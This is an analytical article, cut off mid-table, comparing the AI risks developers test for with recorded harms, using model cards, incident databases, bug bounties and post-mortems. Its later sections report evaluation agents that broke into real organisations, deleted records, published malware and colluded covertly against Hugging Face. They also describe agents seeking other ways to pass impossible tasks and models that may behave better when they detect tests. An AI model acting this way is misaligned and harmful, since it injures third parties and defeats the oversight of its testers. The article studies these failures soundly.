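Developers' two main worries, bias and system failure, come true fairly often. The biggest gap between the risks they attend to and the harms that happen is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", but the model's card didn't say who might misuse the faces or who might get hurt.

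Academic researchers came closer to matching the incident record on malicious use, but they wrote far more about inequality, jobs and the environment than the record would suggest. Rao and colleagues consider this emphasis forward-looking because such harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news.

When the researchers tested GPT-4o on risks that people had already sorted for the MIT repository, it chose the same category 83 per cent of the time. Most of its apparent errors involved malicious use, misinformation and system failure, categories that overlap. Errors on this scale could easily explain the small gap in misinformation, but probably not the large gap in malicious use.

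### Do the cards reveal beliefs about harm?

Bias is the most common subject in the cards, and some warnings are very specific, such as one about "biases toward anime female characters". Nothing in them suggests that developers think only of physical harm. But the MIT taxonomy has no category for physical harm, so it can't be used to measure how much attention such harm gets. Injuries from the warehouse robot count as a system failure, as does a language model's poor performance on long texts.

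The belief that harm is a technical fault fits the cards better. Many developers listed narrow technical limits, for example that a model struggles with texts longer than 128 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). Few of them seem to think that harm needs an attacker, since only 4 per cent of their mentions concern malicious use. Earlier interviews showed that red teamers mostly test for attackers. The difference may come from the job, since someone who uploads a model has to tell other developers what it can't do, while a red teamer has to try to break it. If so, neither a model card nor a set of test prompts reliably shows everything its author believes.

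Copying makes the cards even less reliable as evidence of what developers believe. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 3,588 distinct mentions, so each appeared about ten times on average. A developer who adapts a popular model may keep the original card, so one team's paragraph about bias can be counted many times. The percentages may partly reflect which models people adapt most often.

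Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates in this comparison because research papers and news reports also repeat the same risks. However, a developer can copy a model card without reading it, whereas ten research groups that write about a risk have each chosen to do so. The confidence intervals for the gaps are also too narrow if the researchers treated copied mentions as independent.

The researchers give the same 44 and 37 per cent for their final catalogue of 2,863 unique risks. If both sets of figures are right, copying barely affected the shares of the two largest categories. That would be a surprising coincidence, and the researchers don't explain it. The unique risks came from only 2,672 cards, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. Developers who left the section blank may have had no concerns, or may have had many and not bothered to write them down.

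The two lists also cover different technologies. About 62 per cent of the models on Hugging Face were language models, while the incidents also involved cars, robots and facial recognition. A developer who uploads a translation model has no reason to warn about car crashes, so some of the gap would remain even if every developer described their own model's risks perfectly.

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of developers' warnings that concerned malicious use rose fourfold and the share that concerned privacy and security rose sixfold, though both remained small. Rao and colleagues suggest these shares rose because more models could handle images and sound. Over the same period, the share of cards with any section on risk fell from 17 to 14 per cent.

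### Where the 69 per cent comes from

The finding that 69 per cent of AI harms arise in human-AI interaction comes from *Decoding Real-World AI Incidents*, an article that De Miguel Velazquez and three colleagues published in 2024. They sorted incidents using a scheme from Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which has three layers:

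- **Capability** covers the AI system itself, including its outputs, training data and safety filters.
- **Human interaction** covers people's experience of using the system and its effects on them.
- **Systemic impact** covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

Human interaction is a broad category. Rao and colleagues, who followed the 2024 article's method of classifying incidents, instructed GPT-4o to include overreliance, excessive trust and "how easy it is to use a model for malicious ends" in this layer. The category could therefore include both a criminal who clones a voice to rob a pensioner and a lonely user who becomes dependent on a chatbot. Interaction harm in the narrower sense, which builds up as someone uses a system over time, must make up a smaller share than the whole category, and perhaps a much smaller one.

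Overreliance and loss of human agency make up only 2 per cent of incidents in the table above, but other counts differ widely. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted 1,901 incidents into the same three layers and assigned about 25 per cent to human interaction, 58 per cent to capability and 17 per cent to systemic effects. Their sample covered only registered companies, so it included many Tesla crashes but left out OpenAI, whose chatbot appears in many reports of harm to users.

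These studies are also less independent than they appear, because Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs co-wrote the 2024 article as well as *The AI Model Risk Catalog* and the study of company filings. Even with a shared author, the studies produced figures of 69, 25 and 2 per cent, which suggests that the answer depends mostly on which incidents researchers include and how they define interaction.

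De Miguel Velazquez says that less than 10 per cent of safety evaluations in 2024 covered interaction, but cites the paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which appeared in October 2023. The likeliest explanation is confusion with a paper on gaps in safety evaluation that Maribeth Rauh, Laura Weidinger and many of the same colleagues published in October 2024. Either way, the figure is too old to describe current testing, since OpenAI introduced its emotional reliance test only in October 2025.

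The evidence that such a gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is this size. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed safety evaluation in 2023, found significant gaps, and called on developers and funders to build new tests and extend existing ones. Most benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' more recent review use a single-turn format, which also suggests a gap.

Better tests of long conversations would still miss many victims. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analyses 499 reported incidents and finds that most resulted from how people used the technology but harmed somebody other than the user. For example, a woman whose face appears in a deepfake may never have used the software that made it. To protect her, testers would have to examine what a user can do to other people, which tests of the user's own well-being don't measure.

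### How well do incidents fit the folk theories?

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about. An AI failure (an error, a malfunction or bias) contributed to 89 of them. An engineer who believes that all harm comes from technical faults would therefore have trouble explaining more than half of the sample. Most of the incidents were also unintentional, which would be hard to explain for an engineer who believes that harm requires an attacker.

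Some of the unintentional incidents involved what Hoffmann calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but causes damage where people use it. Chicago's police, for instance, introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. An evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to arrest anyone on arrival. A test of how accurately ShotSpotter recognises gunshots would not have revealed these effects.

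Starbucks had a similar problem with software that scheduled shifts according to how many customers it expected. The software saved the company money, but workers' hours varied wildly and often changed at short notice. An engineer could have foreseen this by asking a barista, without any knowledge of machine learning.

Even engineers who plan for attackers may have the wrong kind in mind. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, most recent incidents involving malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks. Red teamers have often concentrated on requests for weapons and malware. The severity of a biological attack may justify this focus, but a low attack success rate on such requests doesn't measure how well people are protected from scams, such as a call that uses a daughter's cloned voice to ask for money.

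### What companies will pay outsiders to find

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A bounty's rules show which problems the company will pay to hear about. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI in their policies.

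The researchers then compared these policies with 320 incidents that involved 47 of the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The gap between the two percentages is not meaningful, because one is a share of incidents and the other a share of companies, but very few companies invited reports about some of the most common kinds of incident.

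The policies were much more likely to accept reports of problems that resembled traditional computer security issues. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an outsider copies a company's model, accepted reports of that. Only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, as did one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations. Yet model theft and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) together accounted for less than 10 per cent of the incidents.

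Some of the companies' reasons resemble the belief that harm needs an attacker. Google rejected jailbreaks partly on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This makes sense in ordinary security, where someone who breaks into their own account hurts nobody else. But a chatbot's user may also be the person at risk. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to act, the whole conversation takes place in that user's own session.

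Other reasons are practical. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's safety are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. A bounty works best when an outsider can demonstrate a flaw, an engineer can repair it and the company can pay for it once. A tendency to stereotype women doesn't fit that procedure, so an engineer could care a great deal about it and still exclude it from the programme.

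A company that excludes a problem from its bounty may still handle it elsewhere. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI reports to a separate channel without offering a reward, and Google ran a separate programme for abuse. Piao and colleagues did not examine red teaming or other internal tests, so their findings are good evidence of what companies pay outside security researchers to find, but only indirect evidence of what companies test themselves.

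Who does the testing may matter as much as the rules. In December 2021, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Most adults would have ignored the suggestion. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers test general-purpose AI as if every user were a typical adult, partly because red teams consist mostly of adults with technical jobs. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a conversation that seems friendly to a child. This could plausibly explain how a folk theory survives years of testing, but Williams and Scurrell base their account on a selection of known incidents and collected no data on what red teamers believe.

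### Did developers' preferences cause the incidents?

Comparing the risks developers attend to with the harms that happen can't show that a developer's assumptions led to an incident. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to make that connection. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for 171 tasks. Respondents chose between opposite traits in 12 pairs, such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable.

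The researchers also found 286 workplace incidents in the AI Incident Database and matched as many as they could to the tasks. They then had a language model read the news reports and judge whether the system had a trait that workers didn't want, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had had the opposite trait. For example, a lawyer drafting a document might want a practical assistant and get an imaginative one that invents court cases.

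By this method, unwanted traits caused 83 per cent of the incidents. The researchers attributed 74 per cent of the mismatched tasks to developers, because the surveyed developers preferred the traits that had caused the incidents. Developers cared more than workers about speed and efficiency, and less about precision and explanations.

That attribution is too strong. The developers in the survey may not have built any of the systems in the incidents, and the teams that did may have had other preferences. News reports also seldom contain enough detail to establish what would have happened with a different design. And a developer may prefer a fast system because employers reward speed, so the result doesn't separate belief from incentives.

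The study has one advantage over most gap analyses, because it asked developers what they thought instead of inferring it from their documents. It shows that developers and workers want different things from the same tool, and that some of the traits developers prefer appear in reports of things going wrong.

### What incident databases leave out

All of these comparisons use recorded incidents as the measure of real harm. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) compared the new AI Incident Database to aviation's records of its failures. But airlines and pilots report many incidents themselves, while AI companies seldom do. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, 2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents and found that developers and the organisations using the systems rarely reported them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies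 had reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents to investors.

AI incident databases depend heavily on the press. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that finds incidents in international news outlets, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, but most of these also rely on news stories. Hoffmann points out that such collections overrepresent incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. For example, a deepfake of a politician is more likely to be reported than a wrongly rejected claim for housing benefit. Some of the gap in malicious use may therefore reflect journalists' interests rather than developers' neglect.

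The press also misses many security flaws. Piao and colleagues note that companies may fix a flaw quietly and that a successful attacker may go undetected. The mismatch they found between bounties and incidents could therefore be smaller than it looks, since a company would prefer to keep the theft of a model private.

Journalists have informal ideas about what counts as AI harm, and these can change quickly. TIME magazine reported that incidents involving interaction between people and computers rose in 2025, including cases of so-called ChatGPT psychosis, while reports of AI discrimination and misinformation fell. More people may really have suffered these breakdowns, but reports can also rise once a problem has a name, because reporters know what to ask about and families know what to call it. If journalists and engineers overlook the same harm, comparing news reports with the risks engineers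 attend to will not reveal it.

The number and kinds of recorded incidents also change from year to year. Williams and Scurrell cite counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to weak or unreliable systems fell. Discrimination was the largest category when Rao and colleagues made their comparison. In a later count by the AI Incident Database, malicious use was the largest, with 283 incidents, followed by system failures with 261 and discrimination with 219. If a developer wrote a model card in 2022 and never updated it, its account of the risks would seem to become less accurate over time.

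Slow harms may never enter an incident database, because an incident needs a date and an identifiable event. If a student gradually stops learning to write because a chatbot does the homework, there is no date or event to record. Hoffmann gives this kind of overreliance as an example of a slow harm, along with AI's energy use and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, but we can't infer from this that such harms are rare, because the count would be just as low if they were widespread but had no identifiable date.

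Like single-turn tests, the incident record often misses dependence as it develops, because journalists usually hear about it only if it ends in a death or a lawsuit. Developers or outside researchers could follow a group of users for several months and compare them with similar people who don't use the product. This would estimate harm without relying on anyone to notice an incident.

Incident databases also leave out the harms that testing prevented. Suppose malware and emotional dependence would each cause 100 incidents a year if nobody tested for them. A company tests only for malware and prevents 90 of those incidents. The database then contains 10 malware incidents and 100 dependence incidents. A gap analysis would make it look as if the company had tested for the wrong risk, although its tests had prevented nearly half of the incidents. The company should start testing for dependence,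 but it would be a mistake to drop the malware tests to do so.

The problem is worst for rare but extreme harms, which may have no recorded incidents. If a database contains no AI-enabled biological attacks, that may be because safeguards worked or because an attack was unlikely even without them. For more common harms, researchers could take similar products that did and didn't go through a particular test and compare how often their users were later harmed.

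## What do incident post-mortems show about the tests that were not run?

In most of the incidents described here, the developer already knew something about the danger that its tests missed. Uber trained its test drivers to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, but its self-driving software didn't account for them. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the company released a sycophantic model. The post-mortems rarely show that a test was missing because of a mistaken belief.

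A test may be missing because nobody imagined the harm, because people imagined it but ranked it low, or because they took it seriously but found it hard to test. A folk theory is the most natural explanation when nobody imagined the harm. It can also explain a low ranking, if people wrongly thought the harm was unlikely. The table gives the most plausible reason for each missing test.

| Incident | Missing test | Likely reason | Basis |
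|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | A person crossing away from a crosswalk | Imagined, ranked low | Inferred |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Sycophancy | Imagined, ranked low | Largely stated by OpenAI |
| ChatGPT safeguards, 2025 | Distress in a long conversation | Unclear | OpenAI gave no date for when it learned of the problem |
| Cybersecurity tests, 2026 | An exercise with no permitted solution and real systems within reach | Not imagined | Stated by Anthropic |
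| Cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Whether the exercise was sealed off | Imagined, ranked low | Inferred |

None of these incidents needed a malicious user, which is not unusual. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 failures of AI agents that no attacker triggered. By contrast, an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

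On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

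The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch erased the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The design also "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the software didn't treat crossing the road as a likely goal for anyone away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

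The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber's design did not account for people crossing the road outside crosswalks. A wider definition of harm would not have helped, because everyone at Uber must have known that a car can kill people. The company also knew that people jaywalk. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

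The most likely explanation is that Uber relied on the operator to avoid jaywalkers. The NTSB says the company's strategy assumed that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take control in time. If so, Uber had anticipated the danger but given it a low priority in the software. This is an inference from the design and the training course. The engineers may also have found the problem difficult, since the NTSB says identifying objects is a challenge for any automated driving system.

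The assumption that operators would stay attentive was itself a folk theory that Uber could have checked. This operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Researchers in many fields had already documented automation complacency, the tendency of people supervising an automatic system to stop paying attention. Uber itself had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it checked video from inside the cars infrequently.

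During the same period, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the second operator's job simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Belief and incentive are hard to separate here, because a company that wants more cars on the road has a reason to believe that one operator is enough.

After a Volvo driven by Uber's software hit a pedestrian, Volvo ran the missing test of whether its factory-fitted emergency braking would have prevented the crash. Uber had switched that system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.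 Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Those simulations used details of the crash that nobody could have had in advance. But a general test with a person crossing away from a crosswalk would not have required them, and Uber was already staging such scenes for its trainees. Its accident record would have been less help, because 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved another vehicle hitting the test car, and in none did the test car hit a pedestrian.

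When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and it kept a person's movement history when it reclassified them. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department, which it had lacked before the crash, and limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

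### An update that users liked

The sycophantic GPT-4o update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and in a trial with users. The in-house experts who tried the model were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

The trial was poorly suited to finding the sycophancy, because users' approval had probably helped to cause it. OpenAI had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The trial then judged the model partly by the same buttons. Someone who enjoys flattery will press thumbs-up in both training and the trial, so the trial result adds little independent evidence that the model is good for people.

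OpenAI first explained the problem on 29 April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes it as saying that it had focused too much on users' immediate reactions and too little on how their use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, OpenAI disclosed that staff had already been discussing the risk for a while and that it had launched the update despite testers' unease. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had called the first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

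The second account places sycophancy among the harms that developers imagined but ranked low. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and OpenAI said it had reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it tracked. The decision to trust the trial fits a belief that popular models must be good for their users, but OpenAI did not say that anyone held this belief. An equally good explanation is that managers were weighing a favourable number against a vague feeling.

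The harm is less certain than in the Uber case. In its account, OpenAI named dangers such as risky behaviour and emotional over-reliance but identified nobody who was hurt. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination block a launch, even when the only evidence was an imperfect measure or testers' judgement. It also planned an optional trial in which users could give direct feedback before a release.

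### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give a reply that broke its safety rules.

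Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with support. A single-turn test could check both behaviors but would have missed the failure OpenAI now described, which appears only after many messages.

This gap is hard to classify because OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness, without saying when. If its researchers knew in 2023, they either ranked the problem low or had no good way to test for it. If they learned of it from the crises in 2025, they probably hadn't imagined it. The difference could matter a great deal in court. OpenAI says a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT are now part of a single proceeding in California. The claims are allegations, but the litigation might bring out internal records that show what staff knew and when.

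OpenAI wrote that its first safeguards had given priority to acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. As an example of the latter, it described a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might miss the danger and encourage the idea by responding with curiosity. The user hasn't asked for anything forbidden. OpenAI's statement establishes the priority but not the reason for it. Its staff may have thought of harm as a forbidden request, or they may simply have started with the cases most likely to end in death. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and called such failures rare.

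In October, OpenAI also reported that, with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, it had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. According to the underlying numbers in heise online's *ChatGPT*, about 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed signs of a condition such as psychosis or mania. GPT-5 responded to such conversations as OpenAI wanted in 27 per cent of cases before the update and 92 per cent afterwards.

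In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Readers can't tell from this relative improvement how often the model still fails. The 27 per cent figure may exaggerate the problem in ordinary use if OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test, as it did for others. All of these figures measure agreement with OpenAI's own standards, not what happened to the users.

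OpenAI has since tested longer conversations directly. According to The Decoder, the company claimed that the updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI later introduced evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. For a subsequent model, GPT-5.5 Instant, it reported that safe responses had improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases where the user might harm others. OpenAI still calls recognising a risk that becomes clear only over time a "difficult, long-term challenge". That difficulty may partly explain the original gap in testing, though the later evaluations show that some kind of test was possible.

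### Tests that did harm themselves

Developers test how well a new model can break into computer systems to learn which safeguards it needs. They give an AI agent a fictional target and ask it to find a hidden piece of information. To measure everything the model can do, they run it without some of the public version's safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in such exercises had entered the systems of real organisations.

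Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the exercises had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

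Anthropic wrote that an exercise built entirely from made-up scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". This statement is about as close as a developer has come to writing down a folk theory of harm and rejecting it. The theory is that a test can reveal danger but can't cause any, because its targets are invented. Anthropic did not attribute this view to particular employees, so readers have to infer that its staff held it.

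Anthropic's conduct fits the theory fairly well. In spring 2026, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic had relied largely on the exercise's configuration to keep models off the internet. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

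The simpler of the two missing tests was a check that the exercise was sealed off. Anthropic must have been able to imagine a leak, since people build sealed environments because they worry about what might get out. The check also doesn't seem especially hard. Anthropic probably ranked the danger low because it trusted the arrangement it had.

The other missing test concerned the models' behaviour. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. It said its tests "did not anticipate" the incidents. No other developer in these four cases said so plainly that it had failed to imagine something. Anthropic had already observed milder versions of the same behaviour, in which models explained away inconvenient evidence or acted recklessly to finish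 a task, but it had not imagined the circumstances that would make this tendency dangerous.

Anthropic then built a simulated version. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

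Anthropic also asked outside testers to start checking before every evaluation that the exercise is sealed, confirming that it has a solution, stating which targets are permitted, and monitoring the model so that they can stop it. It asked them to write instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.

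The OpenAI incident was larger. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The agents obtained limited private data and many credentials, and entered other organisations' systems.

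Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to get a passing score, though a tester might reasonably have expected them to fail and stop. Checking which tasks had solutions would have been laborious, because it isn't always obvious whether a software flaw can be exploited, but OpenAI could have limited how long agents spent on tasks no model had ever solved.

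OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, a team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Staff may have assumed that whatever happened inside a test was harmless, lacked information that colleagues had, or been reluctant to interrupt the work, but the published accounts don't show which of these explanations is right.

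After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It also delayed some training runs. The way it trained the models may be a deeper problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

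Anthropic, like OpenAI with GPT-4o, gave more weight to users' clear preference for a model than to weak evidence of a problem with its behaviour. It trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks where the only correct response was to accept failure. The version without that practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers the choice a mistake.

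### Would anyone have noticed at the time?

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after an event, to think it was more predictable than it was. It strongly affects post-mortems because investigators search the records for warnings and nearly always find some. OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, which now looks important. Judging whether OpenAI should have acted on that feeling requires knowing how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless.

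Suppose that testers are uneasy about eight out of 20 updates, and that one of those eight proves harmful. A company that held back all eight would stop the harmful update and seven others. That might be worthwhile, but the decision to launch looks less foolish when one considers all eight updates than when one considers only the harmful one. A similar caution applies to the alert on 27 June, because on-call staff deal with many alerts and the post-mortem naturally picks out the one that mattered. OpenAI's technical report makes a similar allowance when it says that some early signals could have prompted a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight".

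Evidence from before an incident is less vulnerable to this bias. Uber was already training operators to deal with jaywalkers. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy before the update, and Anthropic had described reckless behaviour in earlier documents about its models. By contrast, OpenAI's statement that it "learned over time" that safeguards weaken is retrospective, and people can easily misremember when they learned something.

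A quick fix doesn't show whether the original team lacked the idea for a test or the incentive to build it. Anthropic built its simulation within about six weeks of disclosing the first incidents, so technical difficulty can hardly have been the only obstacle. But by then the team knew exactly which situation to simulate, and its managers had every reason to pay for the work.

### Who writes the account?

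A company takes less legal risk by saying it didn't foresee a harm, so an admission that it did is more credible. OpenAI's disclosure that it had discussed sycophancy and overruled its testers' doubts is therefore more convincing than a claim of surprise would have been.

Anthropic's two accounts show how much an early explanation can change. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. It had also found a fourth incident that its first search missed. The first account was convenient for Anthropic because it put much of the blame on a configuration error, but Anthropic corrected it within six weeks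 and attributes the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

The revised account may suit Anthropic in other ways. The company argues that the difficulty of testing is one reason to slow the development of the most advanced AI, a policy it already supported. It also suggests that its newer models behave better because they were trained better. The UK government's AI Security Institute had a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5 during its own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether newer models improved because of training or because they detected that they were being tested. If they behaved better only because they detected the tests, the new evaluations would make them look safer than they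 are.

OpenAI's statements on mental health raise similar doubts. In August 2025, it wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention, but The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from that January listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. Critics can overstate things too. Psychiatric Times ran the headline *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), but the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could fail, not that ChatGPT had caused anyone's illness.

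Outside investigators can correct for some of this, depending on their access. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its findings.

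METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Its report therefore contains far more about why agents joined the attack than about why staff let the evaluation continue, and identifying a folk theory would require knowing the staff's reasons.

The NTSB was in a stronger position because Congress created it to investigate accidents, it assigns no blame, and US law prevents people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. Its investigators could also check people's accounts against independent records. Uber's operator told them she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity, and her phone records showed it was streaming a video. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigators of AI incidents to have complete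 transcripts, access to the models and the ability to interview staff. Interviews soon after an incident could at least record what employees thought a test was for, and what they thought could go wrong, before the official explanation influenced their memories.

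## Do researchers of catastrophic AI risk have blind spots of the same kind?

Some AI researchers think the harms most worth testing for are sudden, extreme and caused by a model's capabilities. This belief can also leave gaps, since a chatbot can isolate a lonely user without any dangerous capabilities. But people who worry about catastrophes have mostly published their reasons, and the companies that act on those reasons openly leave other harms to other teams, so the gaps look more like priorities than oversights. The weakest part of the argument for putting catastrophes first is the probability of a disaster, which nobody has measured.

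### What the company frameworks track

A frontier safety framework sets out which dangers would make a developer add safeguards or hold back a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections.

The latest versions from the three best-known developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

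| Developer | Main dangers | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Existential threats, destabilised global systems or similar |
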